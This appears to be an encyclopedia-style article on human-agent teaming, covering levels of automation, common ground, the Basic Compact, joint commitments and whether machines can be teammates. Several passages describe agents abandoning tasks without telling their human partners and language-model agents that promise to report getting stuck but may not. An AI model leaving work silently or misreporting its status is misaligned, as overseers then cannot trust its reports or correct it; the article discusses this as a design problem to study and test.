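# Human-agent teaming: common ground, interpredictability and directability in autonomous systems

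## What human-agent teaming is and where the idea came from

Human-agent teaming is the study and design of groups in which people and autonomous machines, such as robots, drones or software, work on one task as partners. The field draws on robotics, computer science and human factors (the study of how people work with technology). Its starting point is that a machine can do its job well and still be a poor partner, because coordinating with others takes additional abilities.

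Van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues (2019), of the Dutch research organisation TNO, give a typical example in which a base commander and a swarm of surveillance drones watch the surroundings of a small temporary military base. In normal conditions the drones choose their own sensors, plan and coordinate their flight paths, and select what to send to the commander. This leaves the commander with little to do and only a loose idea of what is going on outside. When a drone detects something suspicious or meets a situation it cannot handle, the commander has to work out quickly what the drones have seen and decide what happens next. This arrangement is usually called management by exception, and its weak point is the switch, when a person who has not been following the situation has to get involved again under time pressure.

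Each drone is an agent, meaning a software or robotic system that senses, decides and acts towards a goal without step-by-step human input. Engineers also call such a system autonomous. In *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011) distinguish two senses of that word. Self-sufficiency is the ability to operate without outside help, as a robot vacuum cleaner does when it cleans a room alone. Self-directedness is freedom from outside control. A Mars rover that NASA engineers control tightly has little of it. The drones have a good deal of both while nothing happens, but lose some self-directedness when the commander intervenes.

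The commander and the drones form a human-agent team, which means at least one person and one agent that depend on each other's work on a common task. Researchers also use the terms human-autonomy, human-machine and human-AI team, mostly for the same thing.

### Dividing tasks between people and machines

Before the idea of human-agent teams, engineers mainly asked which jobs to give to machines. In a 1951 report on air traffic control for the US National Research Council, the psychologist Paul Fitts and colleagues listed what people do better and what machines do better. Fitts's list, also known as MABA-MABA ("men are better at, machines are better at"), stands for a simple approach to function allocation in which each function goes to whichever party performs it better.

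Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology studied the remote operation of underwater robots in 1978. The technology of the day could not support full autonomy, so they proposed supervisory control, in which a person assigns tasks to one or more machines and monitors them. Ideally, the machines finish the tasks without further intervention.

They also described ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic work. At level 1 the computer gives no help. At level 4 it suggests one course of action, at level 5 it carries out its suggestion if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto. At level 10 it decides and acts on its own and ignores the person. Later approaches, such as adjustable autonomy and adaptive automation, let systems move between levels while working.

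Johnson and colleagues argue that even these flexible versions start from the wrong question, which is how independent the machine should be. They argue that a single scale mixes different kinds of work. Finding options, choosing one and starting an action are part of the task itself, while asking, approving and reporting are teamwork. Higher numbers on the scale also don't always mean more autonomy. A machine that only draws up a list of options may effectively control the decision if the person has no other way to learn what the options are, even though it seems to rank below a machine that picks from the list.

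Autonomy also depends on how narrowly one defines the task, and almost any machine counts as fully autonomous if the definition is narrow enough. The driverless cars in the Urban Challenge, a contest run by the US defence research agency DARPA, had to find their way around a course by themselves, but that did not equip them to fetch groceries.

The most important objection for teaming is that the scale doesn't record how moving a function to the machine affects everyone else. If a designer lets the computer go straight from collecting options to choosing one, without waiting for a request, the change appears as progress on the scale. But Johnson and colleagues point out that the person loses an opportunity to redirect the machine and no longer sees the options it rejected.

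Johnson and colleagues recommend that designers start with interdependence, the relationships through which parties manage what they must, or could usefully, rely on each other for. A dependence is hard if the work cannot go on without it, as when a machine needs approval before it starts. It is soft if it is helpful but not necessary, as when a colleague mentions that she is running late or that it has started to rain. Johnson and colleagues suggest that support for soft interdependence separates great teams from good ones, but they offer this as an observation and report no measurements.

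These criticisms apply more to the popular ten-line list than to the work of its inventors, Sheridan and Verplank. Their original table covered only "a single elemental decisive step" and showed what the human and the computer each did, with arrows between them. They also expected more capable machines to increase the need for good interaction with people. Sheridan remarked in 2000 that others had taken the levels more seriously than expected.

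The older question of how to allocate functions remains. *From testbeds to high-stakes work*, a review from May 2026, reports that recent work on robots treats autonomy as having several dimensions, but still addresses which functions should go to the robot, which should stay with the person, and how the division should change with the task. Designers of a human-agent team still have to allocate functions, and they also have to design the links between the partners.

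### From conversation to joint activity

The theory of those links came largely from the study of language. In *Grounding in Communication*, Clark and Brennan (1991) compare conversation to a piano duet. The two players must play the same Mozart piece and match their entrances, exits and loudness. To coordinate at all, they must take for granted a great deal of shared information, which is their common ground. Herbert Clark developed the account in his 1996 book *Using Language*, where he treats conversation as one case of joint activity, in which the parties intend to act together and each party's actions depend on the other's.

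Research on automation in risky work was moving towards a similar idea. In *How to make automated systems team players*, Christoffersen and Woods (2002) argued that many systems of people and machines perform adequately only because resourceful people make up for machines that communicate and cooperate poorly. This reversed the usual view that such systems perform badly because of human error. They asked designers to build in two characteristics from the beginning. Observability lets users see what the machine is doing and will do next, and directability lets them redirect it fluently when they see a need to intervene.

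David Woods and three co-authors then joined the two lines of work in *Common Ground and Coordination in Joint Activity* (Klein, Feltovich and colleagues, 2004), published as a book chapter the following year. They extended Clark's analysis from conversation to coordination in general. They knew that conversation is an imperfect model, since people who chat have no plan to carry out and no leader to obey, so they also looked at relay races, which demand exact timing and long rehearsal; driving in traffic, where strangers coordinate with no common goal beyond getting home safely; and high school football coaching, where players follow directions.

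Across these cases they found three requirements. Partners need common ground, meaning relevant knowledge, beliefs and assumptions that they know they share and that they keep testing and repairing. They need interpredictability, meaning they can predict one another's actions with reasonable accuracy. They also need directability, the ability of one partner to deliberately change what another is doing as conditions or priorities change.

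For the base commander, this means knowing what the drones will treat as suspicious and roughly where they will fly next, and being able to send one back for a second look. The requirements also depend on one another. Klein and colleagues call common ground perhaps the most important basis for interpredictability, because it is hard to predict what a partner will do without knowing its goals and routines.

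The argument is based on comparing human activities. The chapter applies the result to machines, with examples from cockpit automation. But its authors doubted that any machine foreseeable at the time could fully enter the Basic Compact, the usually unspoken agreement to take part in a joint activity and keep it coordinated. The three requirements began as a description of how people coordinate, which engineers could use as a standard for machines.

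They have kept that role. In 2019 van Diggelen and colleagues used them almost unchanged as the basis for a software layer that adds teaming functions to an autonomous system, and tried it on simulated drones. The project was prompted by public debate about autonomous weapons. Critics were calling for "meaningful human control", enough control that people remain responsible for what the machines do. The TNO group saw teaming as a way to preserve that control without giving up what the machines can do alone.

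In April 2026, Attig, Wiebel-Herboth and colleagues started from the same three factors in *Measuring Successful Cooperation in Human-AI Teamwork* when they built a questionnaire on how cooperative an artificial partner seems. One of their studies involved large language models, the technology behind chatbots, which did not exist when Klein and colleagues wrote. The long use of these requirements shows that researchers find them convenient for sorting design problems, but only experiments can settle whether teams that meet them perform better.

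### A second set of requirements

Much of the engineering literature instead uses the terms observability, predictability and directability. These come from Matthew Johnson's group at the Institute for Human and Machine Cognition (IHMC) in Florida, where two of Klein's co-authors, Paul Feltovich and Jeffrey Bradshaw, also worked. Johnson, Jonker, van Riemsdijk, Sierhuis and others set them out in 2014 as part of Coactive Design, a method for developing robots that behave less like remote-controlled tools or isolated automatons and more like interdependent teammates.

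The reasoning behind Johnson's set starts from interdependence. In slides on the theory, IHMC (2017) asks what kinds of relationship people and machines use to manage their dependencies in joint activity, and arrives at these three. The set is close to that of Christoffersen and Woods, who included what the machine will do next under observability, while Johnson lists it separately as predictability.

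Two of the three terms match Klein's easily. Directability appears in both sets. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), an American report on the state of the research, uses Johnson and Bradshaw's definition of it, which covers both influencing others and being influenced by them. Predictability corresponds to interpredictability, although the shorter word doesn't convey that each partner has to predict the other.

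Observability is harder to equate with common ground. It is the degree to which an agent makes its state, knowledge and intentions visible to its partners. Klein and colleagues treat it as one basis for building common ground, so it cannot replace common ground. A drone might display its battery level and route perfectly to a commander who has no idea what the drone will count as a threat.

Common ground can also help a team work together when its members cannot observe one another. Another of TNO's scenarios pairs the crew of a naval minehunter with a swarm of underwater vehicles. Van Diggelen and colleagues consider common ground essential in this scenario because communication under water is poor and the vehicles may have to solve problems out of contact with the crew. The choice of vocabulary therefore affects what a designer looks for, because an engineer can build a display into one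 machine and inspect it, whereas common ground exists only between partners and includes what they knew before the work began.

### What counts as a team, and who studies it

The main review of the field's experiments, led by O'Neill and published in 2022, found 76 experimental studies that met its criteria. It defined a human-autonomy team as one or more people and one or more autonomous agents who depend on each other in both their activities and their outcomes. Under this definition, everyone involved recognises each person and agent as a unique member with a distinct role, and the members pursue a common goal as a collective. O'Neill repeats the definition in *Future Directions in Human-Autonomy Teams Research*.

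The review used the ten levels to decide which machines are independent enough to count as autonomous agents. A system qualifies from level 5, where the computer carries out its own suggestion once a person approves. The scale that Johnson and colleagues criticized therefore determines which studies count as evidence on teaming. O'Neill himself lists it as an open question whether this threshold is enough to tell a teammate from a tool.

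Lyons, Sycara and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Autonomy Teaming*, argue that the difference between automation and autonomy depends partly on how people perceive the machine, as well as on its design. In their example, a pilot sets an advanced autopilot much as one picks a floor in a lift, but would probably balk at flying a dangerous mission with an autonomous drone in place of a trusted wingman. The pilot's life depends on a machine in both cases, but with the drone the pilot also has to believe that it will help when needed and understands the threats as the pilot does.

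TNO's drones only partly fit O'Neill's definition. They act on their own and share a goal with the commander, but their skills are so similar that one can readily replace another, and it is hard to say what distinct role any single drone has. The swarm as a whole is a better candidate for a team member. *Defining human-AI teaming the human-centered way*, a 2023 scoping review, reserves the word "teaming" for the most interdependent kind of collaboration and also requires some social bonding.

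Defence institutions fund and carry out much of this research. The US Army Research Laboratory supported early work by Klein, Woods, Bradshaw and Feltovich, the Air Force Research Laboratory employs two of the four people who wrote the wingman example, and TNO wrote its framework with military users in mind. Universities such as Calgary, Carnegie Mellon, Delft and Lübeck do a large share of the rest. Companies also take part, and several of the researchers who wrote the 2026 questionnaire work at Honda's European research institute. The experiments reflect the military interest, since 57 of the 76 studies in O'Neill's review used simulations of military or emergency work.

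## Joint activity, and whether a machine can take part in it

O'Neill's definition of a team requires people and agents to depend on each other and pursue a common goal. Joint activity, from which Klein and colleagues derived their three requirements, also involves the parties' intentions. Most of the dispute over machine teammates is about those intentions.

### The two criteria

Klein and colleagues call an activity joint if the parties intend to work together and their work is interdependent. It can last a minute, like a purchase at a shop counter, or years, like a paper two researchers write together. The parties need not have chosen it, and may be working together because a manager told them to.

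The requirement of interdependence excludes some activities that look joint. Two musicians who play the same piece in different rooms are not playing a duet, even if their timing happens to match, because neither would notice if the other stopped. Two authors who each write half a paper and combine the halves at the end have worked in parallel. If one of them reads the other's half and rewrites her own to fit it, the work starts to become joint.

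The army example is less obvious because it involves some coordination. Several units set out on related missions and follow a common timetable. But once they have left, they have no further contact and nothing one unit does affects another, so Klein and colleagues don't count this as joint activity either.

The philosopher Michael Bratman calls arrangements of this kind prepackaged cooperation. Cila (2022), in *Designing Human-Agent Collaborations*, explains the idea with two flatmates who agree that one will vacuum before leaving for work and the other will mop in the evening. Each plans with the other's plan in mind, but after that they don't interact. Full cooperation, in Bratman's account, also requires that both are committed to the activity, respond to what the other does, and are ready to help. Surveillance drones that fly a fixed pattern and deliver their pictures at the end of the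 day would be cooperating with their commander only in the prepackaged sense.

The other criterion, intention, excludes people who merely end up next to each other. In *Walking Together*, the philosopher Margaret Gilbert imagines Sue Jones out walking alone when a man in a black cloak starts walking about a foot away from her. They are now walking side by side, but not out on a walk together.

Road traffic is a borderline case. Drivers depend on one another at every junction and coordinate by signs and rules. Cohen and Levesque (1991), in *Teamwork*, do not count this as teamwork, but they do count drivers who decide to travel as a convoy as a team. Klein and colleagues agree that strangers on a road are not a team, but think that even strangers have a minimal agreement to follow the rules. In their view, coordination is broader than teamwork, and the agreement behind it can be weak or strong.

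### The Basic Compact

Klein and colleagues call this agreement the Basic Compact. The parties renew it continually as they work. Each agrees to set aside some of its own short-term goals, be reasonably predictable, acknowledge signals, help repair misunderstandings, and tell the others before dropping out. Even two people having an angry argument keep to the compact as long as they want to keep arguing.

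Their main illustration is a simplified version of Cohen and Levesque's convoy. Bob wants to drive home from a party but doesn't know the way. Alice does, and she is going to a place not far from his home, so he can follow her car, but not if she speeds through traffic or runs red lights. Once she agrees to lead him, she is obliged to drive more slowly, keep her mind on the task, avoid manoeuvring around knots of traffic, and pass up a shorter route if it is more complicated. Bob has to stay with her and let her know when he recognises his surroundings. Neither may leave without telling the other.

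They also have to make the agreement directly with each other. Suppose a friend tells Alice that Bob will follow her, but Bob never learns whether she agreed. When she turns down a series of side streets, he may decide that she is lost and leave, while she circles back to look for him. If he takes a wrong turn, she may decide that he now knows his way and drive home. Even if the friend passed on every message correctly, the drivers don't know what they can count on each other to do. A commander who takes over a swarm of drones that someone else has briefed is in a similar position to Bob.

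*On Acting Together* (Levesque, Cohen and Nunes, 1990) shows why it isn't enough for both drivers to intend to do their part and to know this about each other. If Alice realises that she doesn't know where Bob lives, she can no longer lead him there. A rational agent gives up a goal that it believes to be impossible, and nothing in her original intention stops her from simply driving off. The possibility of such private discoveries causes trouble even when nobody makes one. If Bob has to pull over because of a problem with his car, Alice may think he has found his way, and Bob may be afraid to pull over because he can foresee this.

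Their solution is a definition of joint commitment that includes a duty to inform. They first define a weak goal. Agent x has a weak goal p, relative to a partner y, if one of the following holds:

- x does not yet believe that p is true, and wants it to become true;
- x believes that p is true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this;
- x believes that p will never be true, and wants x and y to mutually believe this.

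Two agents who are jointly committed to p for a reason q then satisfy the following condition:

JPG(p, q) = MB(¬p) ∧ MG(p) ∧ [WMG(p) until MB(p) ∨ MB(□¬p) ∨ MB(¬q)]

JPG stands for "joint persistent goal" and MB for "mutual belief". MG(p) means that the agents mutually believe that both want p, and WMG(p) that they mutually believe that both have p as a weak goal. The symbol □¬p means that p will never be true. In a joint persistent goal, the agents mutually believe that p is not yet true and that both want it. They keep at least the weak goal until they mutually believe that p has come about, that it never will, or that the reason for it no longer holds.

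Under this definition, if Alice discovers that the trip is hopeless, she can stop trying to lead Bob home, but she is then committed to making sure that they both know it is hopeless. Bob also can't give up just because he suspects that Alice has. Levesque and colleagues use the definition to predict when partners will talk to each other, and to explain why contracts usually specify something concrete to deliver, since a party has to be able to show that it has done its part.

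The proof assumes that the partners can always eventually reach the correct mutual belief. This is a serious restriction for some human-agent teams, such as TNO's minehunter crew, whose underwater vehicles may be out of contact just when something goes wrong. Levesque and colleagues suggest using the reason q to get around this. The partners can agree in advance on an expiry date, after which both know the commitment has lapsed even if neither has heard from the other.

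Leaving a joint activity is often reasonable, but leaving without a signal causes harm. The remaining partner keeps relying on the compact and interprets what happens next as if it still held. Klein and colleagues contrast this with a driver who turns on the emergency blinkers while rushing someone to hospital. Other drivers then know that this driver is no longer following all the rules, and they can keep their distance.

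Partners notice an unannounced exit from a joint activity sooner when their actions are tightly connected. In a relay race, everybody sees at once that a runner hasn't taken the baton. If a drone leaves its sector without reporting it, the commander may not notice for an hour and meanwhile take the lack of alarms to mean that the sector is safe. Klein and colleagues observed that agent-based systems sometimes failed to report that they had finished or abandoned a task.

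Keeping to the compact takes time and effort, and Klein and colleagues list four coordination costs:

- synchronisation overhead, the time that one party loses waiting for another to finish;
- communication overhead, the effort of managing a handoff;
- redirection overhead, the time and energy that a team wastes after someone has called out a new direction but before everyone has been able to change course;
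- diagnosis overhead, the added difficulty of tracing a problem when many moving parts could have caused it.

Coordination takes time and effort, so a team can have too many members. Four runners typically share a 400-metre relay. With twenty-four, each runner would be fresher, but the team would lose more time in handoffs than it gained. Cutting back on signals saves effort at first but makes a breakdown more likely later. In return for this effort, according to Cohen and Levesque, the parties get a way of sharing the load that can survive certain failures and misunderstandings.

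### Finding out who depends on whom

Coordination takes effort, so designers need to know where it is worth supporting. *Coactive Design* (Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2014) starts from capacity, the knowledge, skills, abilities and resources that someone needs to do an activity competently alone. A robot that fetches a can of soda has to know where the refrigerator is and be able to reach it, open it and pick out the right can. It also needs enough battery charge, and enough speed if the person wants the soda within 30 seconds. If the robot lacks any of these in a given situation, it depends on others for that activity.

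Dependence in this sense is a fact about one party, and interdependence is a relationship that the parties set up to deal with it. That relationship can create further dependences. Johnson and colleagues give the example of a blind person who gets a guide dog. The dog makes up for the person's inability to see the way, but the person now needs some means of controlling where the dog goes, and would not need it without the dog. Similarly, when engineers add a machine to solve a problem, someone then has to direct or check the machine.

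A hard dependence arises when a partner lacks a capacity the job requires. Soft dependences can exist even between partners who could each do the whole job alone, as when one person holds a door open for another. Johnson and colleagues think robotics has concentrated on hard dependences, and they intend their method, interdependence analysis, to identify both kinds.

The analysis is a table in which the designer breaks the task into steps, lists the capacities each step requires, and rates the parties by colour. For the party performing the step, green means it can do the step alone, yellow that it is not fully reliable, orange that it has some of the capacity but not enough, and red that it has none. For a party in a supporting role, green means its help would make the work more efficient, yellow that its help would make the work more reliable, orange that its help is indispensable, and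 red that it can't help.

The table below applies this to an invented errand in which a robot fetches a 60-pound crate from a storeroom with a person's assistance.

| Step | Robot performs | Person supports | What the design must provide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive to the storeroom | Green: finds the way alone | Green: can report a blocked corridor and save time | A way for the person to change the robot's route |
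| Recognise the right crate | Yellow: sometimes picks the wrong one | Yellow: can check the choice | A request from the robot when it is unsure, a picture for the person, and an answer that changes the robot's choice |
| Lift the crate | Orange: lifts 50 pounds at most | Orange: must take part of the weight | Signals that show both parties when the other is ready and about to lift |

Only the lifting is a hard dependence. A designer who looked for gaps in the robot's abilities would certainly provide for it and might deal with the unreliable recognition, but would probably overlook the blocked corridor because the robot can already drive there alone. Johnson's three requirements of observability, predictability and directability apply to the last column. For the crate, the person has to see what the robot sees, count on it to ask when in doubt, and be able to change what it does.

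The recognition step is based on a real system that Johnson and colleagues analyse. In 2001, Terrence Fong built a robot that could avoid obstacles but couldn't always tell whether it could drive through them. When it was uncertain, it sent a picture and a yes-or-no question to a person's handheld computer. The dependence remained soft because the robot decided for itself if no answer came in time.

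A full analysis repeats the exercise with the roles changed, for example with the person carrying the crate and the robot looking for it. Changing the roles also helps when the performer is rated red for a step. If the storeroom has a door that the robot cannot open, the designer has to give that step to the person. A red rating in the supporting column means that the performer must do the step without help. Johnson and colleagues found an example in a DARPA contest, where a distant operator could do little to help a humanoid robot keep its balance.

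The colours in the table record the designer's judgement, and Johnson and colleagues admit that choosing a mechanism remains more of an art than a science. Each choice can also alter the other rows, as the guide dog example shows, so the designer has to revise the table as the system develops. Johnson and colleagues also warn against supplying as much information and control as possible, since too much can be as harmful as too little.

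### The argument that machines cannot be teammates

Interdependence analysis treats people and machines alike, and a designer can make the two interdependent by giving each something that the other needs. Nobody can supply the intention to work together in the same way. Klein and colleagues' account of the Basic Compact leads to an argument that machines fall short here:

1. The members of a team must enter into a Basic Compact.
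2. To do that, a party must understand and accept the joint goals and its own role, signal when it is unable or unwilling to take part, and understand such signals from others.
3. Machines lack these abilities.

If all this is true, machines cannot be teammates in the sense that people are. Klein and colleagues drew this conclusion in 2004 and described a basic asymmetry between people and automation. They could imagine some agents one day entering into a reduced form of the compact, as a young child can. Such a partner takes words too literally, misses important parts of what is going on, anticipates poorly and does not grasp nuance. They also mention five-year-olds who help with the dishes. The adult may have as much work as before, but the work is now watching the child.

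Their evidence for the asymmetry includes the online route planners of the time, which could find the fastest route, the shortest one, or one that avoided highways, but not the least confusing one. For that, a planner would have needed information about which parts of the area the traveller already knew and which landmarks they would recognise.

Each step of the argument can be challenged. Whether a team needs a compact depends partly on how "team" is defined. Lyons and colleagues list five requirements for a human-autonomy team: a machine with a high degree of agency, communication, a way for the person to understand the machine's intent, shared mental models (compatible pictures of the task and of each other), and interdependence. They don't list acceptance of a joint goal, but their requirements can still provide much of what a compact does, since a machine that always conveyed its intent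 would also reveal that it was about to leave the joint activity.

The requirements for entering the compact are more contentious. Bratman's demanding conditions for a shared intention require each of us to intend that we act together, partly because the other intends it too, and all of this must be common knowledge between us. As the philosopher Stephen Butterfill points out, you then need to know things about my knowledge of your intentions concerning my intentions. Few machines would meet these conditions, but a five-year-old at the sink with a parent probably would not either, and most people would say that the two are washing up together.

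Levesque and colleagues' definition requires less. It covers beliefs and goals, and what must happen to them when one party learns something new, but does not mention consciousness or a particular kind of mind. They note that "his" in their paper can be read as "its" for robots. By 2004, engineers had used formal models of this type to coordinate software agents and to ensure that when one agent failed, the others were notified. Klein and colleagues considered this a limited success. Programs could keep a simple compact among themselves, but it was difficult to extend the compact to people, who rarely state their goals in a form that a program can process.

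### Teammate, assistant or tool

William Clancey, a computer scientist at NASA, set a much stricter requirement. In *Roles for Agent Assistants in Field Science*, he argued that only conscious beings can collaborate, because collaborators must have projects of their own. A robot has tasks but no project that matters to it, so in his view it can only assist.

To find out what a good assistant would do, Clancey studied about an hour and a half of radio traffic from the second moonwalk of Apollo 17. The astronauts Gene Cernan and Jack Schmitt were talking to Bob Parker, the "CapCom" or single point of contact in Houston. Parker recorded sample bag numbers, reminded Cernan where to find new bags, gave directions to craters, and warned the crew when they had to leave. Clancey thought software could take over many of these tasks. A crew on Mars could not rely on Houston for them, because a message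 to Earth and its reply would take between 10 and 40 minutes.

Besides keeping records, Parker told the crew to take one kind of soil sample instead of another, and interrupted their conversation to repeat the priorities. If this is assistance, an assistant can influence the work considerably. Clancey's distinction therefore depends on what kind of being the partner is, and hardly at all on how much it contributes. That makes the distinction difficult to test by observing teams, and of limited use to an engineer deciding what the software should do.

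In *Don't Confuse Geologists with Their Tools*, Clancey goes further about the Mars Exploration Rovers. He regards them as remotely operated tools that extend the bodies of the geologists on Earth, and thinks even calling them assistants is poetic. He remarks that nobody calls the Hubble telescope a robotic astronomer.

The computer scientist Ben Shneiderman objects to the word "teammate" because of its effect on designers and users. In an extract from his book *Human-Centered AI*, published under the title *Hitting the Books*, he discusses the challenges that Klein and his co-authors set for machine team players. He grants that a perfect teammate sounds appealing, but asks whether designers can deliver one or whether users will be misled and disappointed. He argues that human partners are very different from computers, and he prefers the term "tele-bots", which suggests devices under human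 control.

In Strategic Finance's *Robots Aren't Fellow Travelers*, Lionel Robert of the University of Michigan warns that people who treat humanlike robots as peers may become attached to them and misuse them, expect them to bear responsibility, or form wrong beliefs about what they are suitable for. The article also includes the complaint that the metaphor leads designers to copy human abilities instead of exploiting what computers do differently.

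Sarkar (2023) objects on political grounds that describing a person's use of AI as collaboration gives the machine credit that belongs to the people whose labour went into it, many of them in poorer countries. He too would rather call AI a tool or an instrument. This objection would apply even if a machine met every condition of the Basic Compact.

At the other end of the debate, *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (van Diggelen, Barnhoorn and colleagues, 2018) describes people and machines interacting as "equal team partners". It also presents teaming as a way for people to keep meaningful control, which sounds like the opposite of equality. The equality seems to concern who may start an exchange, while the authority to decide stays largely with the person. The TNO group wants its agents to share information without being asked, anticipate problems,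 warn their human partners and request help. The agents also accept redirection, and in the drone scenario the base commander decides what to do about a threat.

Klein and colleagues had answered Clancey before most of these disputes. They sympathised with his view and agreed that working with a machine was very different from working with a person. They kept the word "teamwork" because it could guide developers towards automation that surprises its users less often. Using the word did not commit them to building an imitation person, just as an aircraft engineer can learn from birds without building flapping wings. Cila similarly uses Bratman's account of human cooperation to find out what agents need, but insists that collaboration with an agent will and should differ from collaboration between people.

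This reply works better for engineers than for users. An engineer who asks what a good teammate would do may well remember to make the machine report that it is giving up. An operator who hears that the machine is a teammate may assume it will report this even if nobody built it to. So both sides can be right, and a company could use the metaphor in its design documents but leave it out of its training manuals. Bruni and colleagues, who build such systems, have found the choice between tool and teammate "quite sterile" and suggest "sidekick" instead, but an operator couldn't tell from that label what to rely on either.

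### Language-model agents

Researchers still use the vocabulary of teaming in the period of large language models. Maathuis (2025), for example, writes of human-AI teaming in the military, where operators analyse battlefield data jointly with decision support systems and commanders work with AI-equipped drones on surveillance and mission planning. Maathuis regards learning between the human and the AI agent as a pillar of effective teaming. The case against machine teammates was based on the machines of 2004, and some of its premises no longer hold.

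The claim that machines can't follow ordinary language well enough to grasp a partner's goals is now the weakest part of the argument. A language-model agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out actions, usually with the help of other software. If someone asks it for the least confusing route home, it can ask which landmarks they know and adapt its directions to the answer. It can also restate an instruction in its own words, object to it, or say that it can't continue. It is therefore no longer fair to say, as a general rule, that machines differ from people in being literal-minded and missing nuance.

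An agent that can talk about a commitment may still not keep it. By Levesque and colleagues' definition, an agent that has promised to say when it gets stuck must remain committed to doing so until both parties know how things stand, however long the task takes and whatever else comes up. A fluent promise at the start is poor evidence that it will. A better test would give the agent tasks that become impossible halfway through and check whether it tells its partner promptly and accurately. Lyons and colleagues observed in 2021 that dialogue systems were improving greatly, but that a machine teammate also had to match its words to the situation and find a good moment to interrupt.

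The comparison with a young child also works less well now that a language-model agent may know more about the task than the person it works for. Adults can supervise a child washing dishes because they are much better at it. A person who knows less than the agent has trouble noticing that part of the work is missing, so the agent's duty to announce that it is leaving the joint activity becomes more important.

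Whether such an agent accepts a joint goal or only acts as if it does depends on what "accept" means. Clancey would still say no, since better language doesn't by itself give a machine consciousness or a project of its own. On the functional reading, acceptance is a matter of degree and may vary by agent and task. Some duties may even be easier for a machine. Alice gives up a quicker way home for Bob's sake, but an agent with no destination of its own gives up nothing by driving slowly.

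## Common ground: what partners must know that they share

Levesque and colleagues included mutual belief in their definition of a joint commitment. Partners need mutual beliefs about much more than the commitment, and these beliefs make up their common ground.

Common ground lets partners communicate in very few words. Klein and colleagues give the example of two anaesthetists during a brain operation. The senior one comes back into the room, looks at the monitors and says "Nice and tachycardic", meaning that the patient's heart is beating fast. The junior replies that this is better than "nice and bradycardic", or slow. The senior doctor can tell from this reply that the heart rate dropped while he was away and that the fast beat came afterwards, but an outsider would need a much longer explanation.

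### Mutual belief

Suppose the army has closed the road east of the base this morning, so that any vehicle on it is suspicious. Call this fact p, and let E(p) mean that the commander and the drone both believe p. Then p is mutually believed if

MB(p) = E(p) ∧ E(E(p)) ∧ E(E(E(p))) ∧ …

A proposition p is common ground between us if I believe p, I believe that you believe p, I believe that you believe that I believe p, and so on without end, and the same holds for you. For a drone, "believing" p can simply mean storing it and acting on it.

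The later terms matter in practice. If both parties have p but the commander doesn't know that the drone has it, she will waste time telling it about the closure or watching the road herself. If the drone has no record that she knows about the closure, it will attach an explanation to every alert. Once she knows what the drone has, and the drone has a record of what she knows, "vehicle, east road" is a complete report.

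Nobody can check an endless list of beliefs. *A Benchmark to Assess Common Ground in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) recounts Clark and Marshall's 1981 proposal that people instead rely on shortcuts, such as having been in the same place, having taken part in the same conversation or belonging to the same community. An officer who announces the closure at a briefing can assume that everyone in the room knows about it and knows that the others do. The drone was not in the room, so its designers have to give it and the commander some other basis for the same assumption.

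Each partner can also only estimate the common ground. Van Diggelen and colleagues follow the philosopher Robert Stalnaker, who holds that speakers presuppose whatever they believe to be common belief. The partners' estimates can differ, and neither can see the other's.

This is why Klein and colleagues make continual testing and repair part of common ground. In Clark's account, one partner presents something and the other gives evidence that they accepted it, perhaps with an "uh-huh" or a relevant next remark. They move on when their understanding is good enough for the purpose. Friends chatting may settle for a nod, while people negotiating a contract want firmer evidence. Partners also try to keep their combined effort low, and a rough description followed by a question is often less work than a perfect one.

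### What common ground is not

Two partners can have the same data without having common ground. When a commander and a drone's software process the same video, the commander may see a farmer while the software classifies him as a threat. Klein and colleagues warn that people who share a view can wrongly assume they also interpret it the same way.

Situation awareness means perceiving what is in the surroundings, understanding it and projecting what will happen next. Team members share it when they have compatible pictures of the current situation. Two officers at separate screens could have identical pictures, but if neither knows what the other has seen, they can't rely on their matching pictures when they talk.

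In an experiment by Gergle and colleagues, which Poelitz and colleagues describe, one person told another how to assemble a puzzle, with or without a view of the other's work. The view helped the pair talk about the pieces and, independently, track their progress. It still helped them track progress when they saw the puzzle from different angles and the view was little use for conversation.

A human-autonomy team needs shared mental models, according to Lyons and colleagues. These models usually come from training. *Improving Common Ground in Human-Machine Teaming* (Wray, Kirk and Folsom-Kovarik, 2022) equates them with the common ground that well-trained soldiers have before a mission starts. Once the mission starts, the common ground also includes what the team has done and what it now faces.

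Partners can maintain common ground without thinking alike. Klein and colleagues expect that partners who differ in training and viewpoint will have to repair their common ground more often, but that these differences will sometimes improve the work because the partners have to reconcile their different understandings.

### Its three parts

Clark divides common ground by when it arises, and the division helps to locate a misunderstanding.

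Initial common ground is what the partners bring to the joint activity. For the drone mission, it includes the map, the rules for reporting, what each drone can do and the unit's conventions. Public events so far are the events in the activity that both partners know about, such as the commander's order at 6.15 to ignore the herders by the well. The current state of the activity is what the partners can perceive now, such as the drones' positions on the map.

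Wray and colleagues use the same parts to analyse a disagreement between an operator and an agent who are monitoring an airspace for air defence. The agent plans to send a friendly aircraft to identify an unknown one visually, but the operator wants the friendly aircraft to patrol. Their initial common ground may differ, if new tactics are to ignore aircraft that aren't heading towards friendly forces and the agent still has the old rule. Their records of public events may differ, if the operator has said that the unknown aircraft is harmless and the agent hasn't stored this. Or the operator may not have noticed the unknown aircraft. The order to patrol would look the same in all three cases, but each calls for a different correction.

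They rate weaknesses in initial common ground and perception as the most urgent for military systems. Initial common ground is weak because tactics and unwritten norms keep changing, and perception is weak because people and machines sense and remember so differently. They base these ratings on their own experience, discussions with other specialists and procurement documents.

### Keeping it up

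Common ground wears away even in a good team, because partners keep receiving different information and interpreting it differently. Klein and colleagues list six activities with which teams maintain it. On an invented morning with the drones, they might go like this:

- Preparing. Before launch, the commander and the swarm's software settle which stretch counts as "the east road" and what the drones will report from it.
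- Sustaining. An hour later, a drone reminds her that it is still ignoring the herders, which gives her a chance to change the order.
- Updating. She has spent ten minutes on the radio to headquarters. The software tells her that drone 3 has landed to recharge.
- Monitoring. The software registers that she has not opened this message.
- Detecting an anomaly. She orders drone 3 to circle a farm, which makes sense only if she thinks it is in the air.
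- Repairing. The software replies that drone 3 is charging and offers drone 4. She accepts, and both parties now have the same drone in mind.

A conventional control program could reject the order to drone 3 with an error code. That would prevent the mistake, but the commander would still have to work out which of her beliefs was wrong.

### The joint action ladder

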